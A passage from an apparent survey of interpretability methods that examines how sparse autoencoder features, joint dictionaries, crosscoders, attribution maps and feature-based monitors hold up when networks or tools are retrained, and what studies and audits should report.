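RSA was much lower than SVCCA, at 0.195 for the two Gemma-2 models. If one set of directions were a rotated copy of the other, all distances would be the same and RSA would be 1. SVCCA can remain high even when one space is a stretched version of the other. The two models therefore seem to share some linear structure but not the same geometry, although incorrectly paired features could also have lowered the RSA score.

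### The limit set by SAE instability

Two models could represent exactly the same features and differ only by a rotation of their activations. If a researcher trained an SAE on each model from a different seed and corrected for the rotation, they should expect only about 42% of latents to match under the SAE settings and matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used on one unchanged model. An overlap of 35% would then be close to the maximum, although without this baseline it would seem to suggest that most features are specific to one model.

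Dividing 35% by 42% wouldn't fully solve this, because stable and unstable latents respond to different things. A safer method would be to train many SAEs on the first model, select the latents that nearly always recur, and look for those in the second model. If several SAEs trained on the second model all lacked one of these latents, that would be better evidence of a real difference between the models.

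Similarity scores can depend more on SAE quality than on which models are compared. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens. The SAEs' average SVCCA similarity at the same layer was 0.376, compared with 0.70 for two different Gemma models with SAEs from a public collection. On average, 2% to 4% of feature pairs passed the filters in experiments with the researchers' own SAEs, compared with 20% to 30% for public ones. The researchers attribute this to the short training. Because both Pythia SAEs were trained on the same model, their lower score can't be due to a greater difference between models.

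### One dictionary for several models

Training one dictionary on several models at once removes the need to match latents afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, ViT from labelled images, and DinoV2 by comparing different views of images and filling in hidden parts. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one set of latents.

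At each training step, the procedure picks one model i at random and encodes its activations a⁽ⁱ⁾ as a sparse code z⁽ⁱ⁾. It then tries to reconstruct the activations of every model j from this code, with the loss

Σⱼ ‖a⁽ʲ⁾ − D⁽ʲ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾‖,

where D⁽ʲ⁾ is the decoder for model j. Reconstruction across models explained some of the variance for every pair, so the code does carry shared information.

Thasarathan and colleagues tested whether each latent was shared by all three models by measuring how evenly its activations were spread among them. The score is 1 if a latent is active equally often in every model, and log 2/log 3, or 0.63, if it is active equally often in two models and never in the third. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 latents in the higher cluster.

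A latent could score 1 even if it responded to 500 patches of cats in one model and 500 patches of trucks in another. The researchers therefore also measured how often a latent was active in all three models on the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, 50% to 80% of activations were shared in this way. Overall, this figure was 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT.

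Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. Among latents that were active in all three models at least 1,000 times, the number of joint activations correlated with importance at 0.89. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because they calculate importance from a latent's average activation. A latent that is active more often tends to score higher on importance and has more chances to be active in all three models together. Correlating importance with the proportion of joint activations would reduce this problem.

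They also compared the joint dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each model. Only 38% of its latents for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart in the ordinary SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But ordinary SAEs also differ from one another when only the seed changes. Matching two ordinary SAEs trained on the same vision model with different seeds would show how much of the difference comes from joint training.

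### How joint dictionaries can mislead

The loss itself favours shared features. Three models give nine combinations of encoder and decoder. A feature that all three models represent can improve reconstruction in all nine, but a feature found only in DinoV2, and unrelated to anything in the other models, can help only in the one combination where DinoV2 is both encoded and decoded. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to leave out model-specific features.

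The dictionary can also merge different features. If one model detects fur and another detects dog bodies, a single latent can have the direction for fur in one decoder and the direction for dog bodies in the other. It will reconstruct both models' activations fairly well and look like a shared feature, unless the training images include enough fur without dogs, such as fur coats, to separate the two.

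*SPARC* (2025) forces the same latents to activate in every model for a given input, so joint activation isn't evidence that the models agree. In experiments on artificial data, *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found that a single sparse autoencoder (SAE), which used the same directions for images and text, merged corresponding features whose directions differed. Separate SAEs, aligned after training, preserved those directions better.

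A crosscoder is a joint dictionary whose encoder reads all the models at once. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the equations for two models, A and B:

z = ReLU(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)

âᵢ = Dᵢz + bᵢ, for i = A or B.

A natural way to find model-specific features is to look for latents whose decoder direction is long for one model and almost zero for the other. But the sparsity penalty can produce this pattern even when both models represent the feature. Suppose the feature has strength 1 in A and s in B, the latent's activation is 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the two decoder lengths. The best length ℓ for B minimises

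(s − ℓ)² + λℓ,

which gives ℓ = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the length is 0.75 for A and 0 for B. The latent appears to belong only to A, although B represents the same feature at a fifth of the strength.

A feature can also look specific to one model because the crosscoder divides it differently for each. The crosscoder might represent a blue square in A with one latent for "blue" and another for "square", but in B with a single latent for "blue square". The "blue square" latent would then seem to exist only in B.

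Thasarathan and colleagues found latents that were active only for DinoV2, including some for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. These differences are plausible because DinoV2's training rewards consistency between views of an image. One could test them by training a simple classifier to detect perspective lines from the activations of SigLIP and ViT. If it succeeded, those models would also contain the information, even though the latents for it were active only for DinoV2.

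### Are retrained models rotated copies?

If two models differ mainly by a rotation, orthogonal Procrustes analysis can estimate it from their activations on matching inputs. Let the rows of A and B be those activations, with the averages subtracted. The method finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖AR − B‖. Because R preserves lengths and angles, it cannot align the two spaces by stretching one of them.

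*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applied this to language models trained separately on different languages. The correct counterpart in the other language was the top match 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. More flexible maps did worse on this test but had lower reconstruction error (0.439 for a linear map with an offset, compared with 0.689 for the rotation). A rotation is therefore enough to find most counterparts, but no rotation can remove all the differences between the spaces.

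*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and concludes that they compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation, explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity matrix as random rotations would be (31.99, compared with an expected 32.00), and their eigenvalues were distributed like those of random rotations.

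The reconstruction result is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In a small transformer trained to track brackets, the SAE also reconstructed random noise well when the noise had the same averages and covariances as the real activations. Explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98 for the noise and 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from other copies. A rotation that only lines up the directions of high variance might therefore be enough for good reconstruction.

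A more direct test of features is whether the same latent activates on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from almost zero before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which still leaves most of the variation in a typical latent's activity unexplained. In the bracket model, McCann also measured the effect of removing each of ten components after aligning the copies' weights. The effects in one copy correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, so the copies seem to divide the computation differently among their components.

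One of McCann's other results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia copies had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers. A decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if those are randomly rotated between copies, its directions should be too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. Perhaps all the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little, since McCann used only 65,536 tokens. McCann doesn't describe the initialisation in the preprint.

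The tests of randomness also leave other possibilities open. The squared distance between R and the identity is 2d − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, so any orthogonal matrix whose diagonal sums to zero is exactly 32 away when d is 512. The matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place meets this condition and has evenly spread eigenvalues, but it isn't random. McCann ruled out a simple reordering of coordinates, but not every other structured rotation. Retrained Pythia models also compute different functions, since they often disagree on individual test questions.

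Several experiments could test the claim:

- Training the SAEs from different starting weights should remove the high decoder cosines before rotation and restore them afterwards, if the copies really are rotated versions of each other.
- Fitting a rotation that matches only the directions of high variance, without using matching tokens, would show how much of the reconstruction depends on variance alone.
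- Elhage and colleagues found that some coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. If the fitted rotation maps these coordinates in one copy onto those in another, it isn't uniformly random.
- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's output. McCann recommends rotating such vectors before using them in another copy, but reports only that unrotated ones transfer badly. Rotated vectors should produce the intended change.

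McCann's LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, proposes a different test, in which the claim is refuted if rotation fails to improve reconstruction for a pair of models with more than 10 billion parameters. This test would be easy to pass, because unaligned reconstruction is usually so poor that even a crude alignment would improve it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models get larger and better, their representations become more alike, even when some models learn from images and others from text. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" both carry information about the same world, so good image models and good text models might represent that world similarly.

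The hypothesis is mainly about the geometry of whole representations, such as which inputs are close together, and two models can have the same features but different geometry. Suppose two models both represent colour and shape, each on its own axis. The first model places red and blue 3 apart and circles and squares 1 apart, and the second swaps these distances. The nearest neighbour of a red circle is then a red square in the first model and a blue circle in the second. The models have the same two features, but their nearest-neighbour overlap on the four combinations of colour and shape is zero.

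High overlap doesn't guarantee shared features either, because rare features may affect neighbour lists as little as they affect CKA.

One statistical objection to the hypothesis is that CKA may no longer grow with model size once it is corrected for chance. As described earlier, Gröger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues disagree about this. Even if Shi and colleagues are right that the growth can survive the correction, it supports convergence in geometry but leaves open whether individual features converge.

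*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) partly links the two by comparing different models' lists of ten nearest neighbours, computed from either their original embeddings or the sparse codes of TopK SAEs trained on those embeddings. Alignment was typically higher for the sparse codes, especially between models trained on different kinds of data. The low alignment of MAE, an image model that had stood out in Huh and colleagues' results, largely disappeared with the sparse codes.

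One would expect this if the models share many features but give them different strengths, or mix them with other information that the SAE leaves out. The evidence is still indirect, because the neighbour lists compare inputs and don't match latents between models.

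## Which interpretability claims instability undermines

An interpretability finding that changes when someone retrains the network may still be correct, depending on what the finding is about. Published findings often leave that unclear. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that the field confuses auditing a model with learning about the world from it. An auditor can check the model against facts or standards, while a scientist hopes to learn something from it that nobody knows yet. Claims about what training usually produces need other evidence, as do claims to have listed everything in a model.

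Take an imaginary classifier that predicts from an image of tumour tissue whether a cancer will return. For one patient's slide, its attribution map highlights the edge of the tumour. The researchers retrain the network with a new seed. The copy is equally accurate, but its map for the same slide highlights the connective tissue around the tumour. The change has different consequences for each of these claims:

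| What the claim is about | Example | Instability that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | "This network's prediction depended on the tumour's edge." | None from retraining, but reruns of the tool may show that the explanation is not the only one |
| Training | "Networks of this design usually rely on the tumour's edge." | Differences between retrained networks |
| The disease | "The tumour's edge helps to predict whether the cancer returns." | Differences between retrained networks, especially ones trained on other patients |
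| Completeness | "Nothing in this network responds to ink marks on the slide." | Differences between reruns of the tool on this network |

### One trained network

The retrained copy has different weights, so its map is not evidence about the original. To check the claim about the original, researchers can blur the tumour's edge and compare the change in the prediction with the change from blurring other areas of the same size. If blurring the edge changes the prediction far more, the original network depended on the edge, even if no retrained copy does.

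Rerunning the tool on the original network is more informative. Some of the disagreement between runs is estimation error, such as that caused by LIME's random patches, and more samples reduce it, but some would remain even with unlimited samples. In the XOR networks described earlier, many different circuits passed the same test, so finding one did not rule out the others.

It is therefore easier to show that the network used the edge than that it used only the edge. Suppose the network predicts a relapse whenever it detects either an irregular edge or dense connective tissue, and this slide has both. Blurring only one of them doesn't change the prediction, because the other is enough to produce it. Researchers would have to blur the two areas separately and together to find out that the network responds to both.

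### What training usually produces

For a claim about training, the retrained copies are the evidence. Suppose the researchers train five copies and find that the tumour's edge receives 62%, 35%, 58%, 41% and 54% of the positive attribution. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 11.5 percentage points. If such shares roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

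50 ± 2.78 × 11.5/√5,

or about 36% to 64%. If the edge takes up 20% of the image, the average copy clearly favours it. The next copy may not, because the 95% range for a single new copy is much wider, at about 15% to 85%. So "networks of this design favour the edge on average" is well supported, while "any network of this design will favour the edge" is not.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) uses intervals of this kind and adopts Christoph Molnar and colleagues' distinction between explaining a fixed model and explaining the "learner". The explanation of a fixed model is uncertain only because computing it involves sampling. The explanation of the learner is the expected result over refitted models, so it is also uncertain because those models differ. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), Molnar and colleagues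 proposed in 2021 to refit the model several times and draw confidence bands around the explanation.

### The phenomenon in the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and their co-authors extend this idea to scientific claims. A single parameter in a simple statistical model can describe something in the world. For example, in their linear model that predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, the slope of 0.77 measures how strongly the two grades are associated. A neural network that uses all the available information about the students predicts better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 compared with 16.0 for the linear model, but none of its weights has such a meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hopeless to learn about the world from single components of such a network, and recommend treating the whole network as a function from inputs to outputs.

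They start from a question that a perfect predictor could answer, such as what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. To estimate the answer, they average the network's predictions over students with that Portuguese grade. If q is the perfect predictor's answer and q̂ the trained network's, the expected squared error is

E[(q − q̂)²] = (q − E[q̂])² + Var(q̂).

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets. The second is the variance between networks trained on different sets. In the example, most of the uncertainty came from differences between models rather than from the limited number of students over whom the predictions were averaged. The estimate was fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and much less precise outside that range, where there were few students.

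Asking about the data in this way can remove some of the instability. In the earlier example, one network outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂, and these two inputs are always equal in the data. The networks' attributions differ, but among cases with x₁ = 3, both have an average prediction of 3, because x₂ is also 3 in those cases. Both networks therefore lead to the correct conclusion that x₁ and x₂ each predict the outcome.

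The tissue classifier may be a case of this. If irregular edges and dense connective tissue usually occur together, either can predict a relapse. Changes in the map don't cast doubt on that, but they do mean that one network's map cannot show which feature matters more. To find out, researchers need slides on which only one of the two occurs.

Changing the seed captures only part of the relevant variance. Woerl and colleagues kept the training data fixed, while Freiesleben and colleagues define the variance over different training sets. If both the data D and the seed vary, the total is

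Var(q̂) = E[Var(q̂ | D)] + Var(E[q̂ | D]).

The first term is the variation between seeds on the same data, and the second is the variation caused by which patients are in the data. Averaging over more seeds reduces only the first. A hospital that trains 100 networks on the same 200 patients could get a very precise average map, yet get a different one from the next 200 patients. New data for every refit are rarely available, so Freiesleben and colleagues resampled the data they had.

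The best objection to treating trained models as random variables is that the networks may be biased. The confidence intervals are valid only if the networks are right on average, a strong assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test. Every network of one design might miss the same pattern, and averaging over designs as well is hard because, as Woerl and colleagues point out, it isn't clear which designs to include. The method also recovers associations, not causes. These are good reasons to distrust a narrow interval, but they apply equally to a conclusion from one network, which also ignores the variance between networks.

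### A complete list of features

Many researchers hope that SAEs can list every feature in a model. According to Paulo and Belrose, researchers might be able to use that list to check safety properties such as "a model will never lie", an example they take from a 2023 article by Olah. The reasoning would be roughly that if the list is complete and nothing on it could produce a lie, the model cannot lie.

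Paulo and Belrose think this hope presupposes that a network has one objective decomposition into features. But the argument needs only a complete list of features, not a unique one. One can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. The two lists have no entries in common, yet each fully determines the colour. Similarly, two SAEs that share no latents could in principle both be complete.

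In practice, SAE dictionaries are incomplete. They leave part of the activations unexplained, and one SAE often has an easily understood latent that another SAE trained on the same model lacks. This is much more damaging than if the two dictionaries described the same features in different coordinates, because someone who searched only the second dictionary for that feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it.

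Training more SAEs may still not reveal a feature that the network has. Suppose the researchers train ten SAEs on the tissue classifier and none has a latent for ink marks. If each SAE had a 26% chance of finding one, all ten would still miss it 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so ten failures cannot rule out a feature that an SAE finds in one run out of four. If the SAEs' training data contained no ink marks, training more of them might never produce such a latent.

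Testing the network's behaviour directly is a better way to check claims of absence. The researchers can add ink marks to clean slides and see whether the predictions change. This test covers only the kinds of marks they try, but it doesn't depend on any dictionary. A claim of presence needs much less evidence, because one latent that responds to ink marks, in one SAE, is enough to refute the claim that nothing in the network does.

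### Agreement without truth

An edge detector is a simple program that draws the outlines in an image. If someone presented its output as an attribution map, the map would be the same for every retrained network but would explain nothing about any of them, because the program never uses the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some real attribution methods come close to this. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed the maps at each step. A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps once the learned weights are gone.

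Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation failed it. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes backwards through a ReLU. Its maps barely changed as the researchers randomized the weights, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. For integrated gradients, the maps stayed similar when the researchers removed the signs of the scores, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

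In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits. If a map of a tissue slide looked the same after researchers retrained the network on randomly assigned patient outcomes, they could not use the map to explain how the tissue relates to the outcome.

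*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later questioned how much these tests prove. It points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and a good method could correctly give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name whichever object belonged to a fixed group that included espresso but not baboons. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

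So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, at least on such tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model. But since both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed their version of the test, they suspect the test is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

The tests can also reward noise, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show. A common way to compare the maps before and after randomisation is structural similarity, which contains the factor

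(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.6 give a factor of 0.60, while two maps of unrelated noise give 0.005. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so a method that produces pure noise does very well.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever g is, so a faithful map gives it a score near zero before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising a single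 layer may hardly change the output.

Binder and colleagues then blurred the areas each method scored highest and measured how much the network's prediction worsened. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients. This may be because the outlines of an object matter to almost any classifier, so a method can highlight important pixels without depending much on the particular network. They conclude that weight randomisation is unsuitable for ranking methods. Researchers still use it as one check among several. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new type of vision transformer.

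If the attribution maps of all retrained tissue classifiers highlighted the tumour's edge, there would be at least three possible reasons. The attribution method might favour outlines, which randomising the weights could reveal. The networks might all rely on the edge, which blurring the edge would test. Or they might all rely on an artefact at the edge, such as darker staining at a hospital that treats sicker patients. The maps would then describe every network correctly but still be misleading about the disease, which only slides from other hospitals could show.

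### How much consistency to demand

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that introduced PW-MCC, argues that researchers should make consistency across SAE runs a priority. If every run gives a different dictionary, others cannot replicate the features or the circuits built from them, and researchers must repeat the laborious work of labelling latents after each run. Consistency would also make it easier to trust an SAE trained on private data that outsiders cannot inspect. The paper also notes that many uses of SAEs, such as steering a model or removing a bias, already assume that the features are well defined.

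That last argument is weaker for a single model. If repeated tests confirm that increasing one latent makes the model more polite, the latent works for steering that model whether or not another SAE would have learned it. Instability matters when someone calls the latent *the* politeness feature or expects another SAE to learn it too.

The best objection is that several valid decompositions may coexist, as the competing circuits in small networks suggest. Song and his co-authors reply that the right kind of SAE can achieve high consistency, and that even a decomposition that is only useful is more useful if it is stable. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the stable dictionary is more correct than the alternatives. A training procedure could produce the same dictionary every time even if many others were equally good. Even an "SAE" whose dictionary is a fixed set of arbitrary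 directions would have a perfect PW-MCC, just as an edge detector used as an attribution method would give the same output after the network is retrained.

They also reply to researchers who care more about circuits and high-level concepts than about single features. They argue that any circuit built on unstable features is itself suspect. The modular-addition networks are a counterexample, because one high-level description fits nearly all of them even though their frequencies change with the seed. Researchers should therefore measure the stability of such a description separately from the stability of the features.

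In the more cautious 2026 version, Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency as a standard measure, mainly for people who design, compare or share SAEs. They say a one-off study of a single model may reasonably use its compute for longer training instead, if it lists the missing consistency test as a limitation. They also stress that a consistent dictionary can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, and that inconsistent features can still be useful for exploration.

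Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing the activation space into categories that can be divided further, rather than as a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their evidence supports this view of current SAEs, but it doesn't show that no true list exists, because SAEs with spare latents disagreed even on artificial data whose true features were known.

Another problem with their view is that "useful" means little without a task. An SAE that is good for steering may be poor at detecting rare behaviour, and one that reconstructs activations well may be poor at both. Anyone who defends an SAE as useful should name the task and compare the SAE with simpler methods on it. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds then matters only as far as it affects performance on that task.

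### Auditing a model and its successor

An auditor who examines one deployed model can mostly ignore the effects of retraining, because the model's weights are fixed. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, the auditor may even study properties with no counterpart in the real world, such as single components or the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. The relevant instability is in the auditor's tool. If one SAE out of five contains a latent for a patient's ethnicity, and changing that latent changes the tissue classifier's predictions, the auditor has found a problem even though the other four SAEs lack the latent.

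If none of the five has such a latent, the auditor should be far more cautious, because they have learned little about whether the model uses ethnicity. Song, Muhamed and their co-authors wrote in 2025 that claims such as safety verification require someone to define how much stability is enough and then verify it. In their 2026 paper, they wrote that stable features may help with safety audits, but warned that people could mistake a high consistency score for a guarantee and trust a flawed explanation in medicine, law or security.

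When a new version replaces the audited model, findings about the old version are only predictions about the new one. Song and colleagues varied only the randomness of training, and they say they did not systematically test changes to the training data or the underlying model. A new version usually differs in both. More of the findings are likely to carry over if the developers fine-tuned the new version from the old weights than if they trained it from scratch, but how much carries over has to be measured.

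Monitors built on internal features can fail without visible signs. Suppose a monitor reads one direction in the old classifier and raises an alarm when the classifier responds to ink marks. In the new version, the same direction may represent something else or nothing. The monitor then raises no alarm, just as it would if the classifier ignored ink marks.

The auditor can detect this by keeping a set of slides with known ink marks. If the monitor flagged 190 of 200 such slides in the old version but only 40 in the new one, either the new version responds less to ink or the direction no longer represents the same thing. Adding ink to clean slides and checking how the new version's predictions change helps to distinguish these explanations. Auditors can therefore reuse mainly the questions and the test material from one audit to the next. They have to find the neurons, latents and directions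 again, or at least retest them, in each new version.

### What a study should report

A study that describes a feature, neuron or circuit as shared, or as missing from another network, should report at least the following:

- What varied and what stayed fixed. "Different seeds" can mean different starting weights, a different data order or both, in the model, in the tool or in both. SAEs that all start from the same weights may agree for that reason alone.
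- The number of runs, and how often each feature recurred. Song and colleagues found two or three runs enough for a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC. That is too few for claims about single features. A latent that reappears in both of two further SAEs might have a recurrence rate of only 22%, because even then it would reappear in both about 5% of the time. If it reappears in all of ten further SAEs, the same reasoning puts the rate at 74% or more.
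- The matching rule, including whether two units could share a partner and whether the match used activations, encoder directions or decoder directions.
- The threshold, preferably with results for several values, because the choice can matter as much as it did for GPT-2's universal neurons.
- The score expected by chance, and whether this baseline came from shuffled inputs or untrained networks, since the two exclude different explanations.

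For the tissue classifier, a short statement would be enough: "We trained 20 networks on the same slides with different starting weights and data orders. In 14 of them, the tumour's edge received more than 40% of the positive attribution, compared with at most 2 of 20 untrained networks." The 95% confidence interval for the share of trained networks that meet this threshold is 46% to 88%. A study of the networks' neurons would also have to state its rule for matching neurons across networks.
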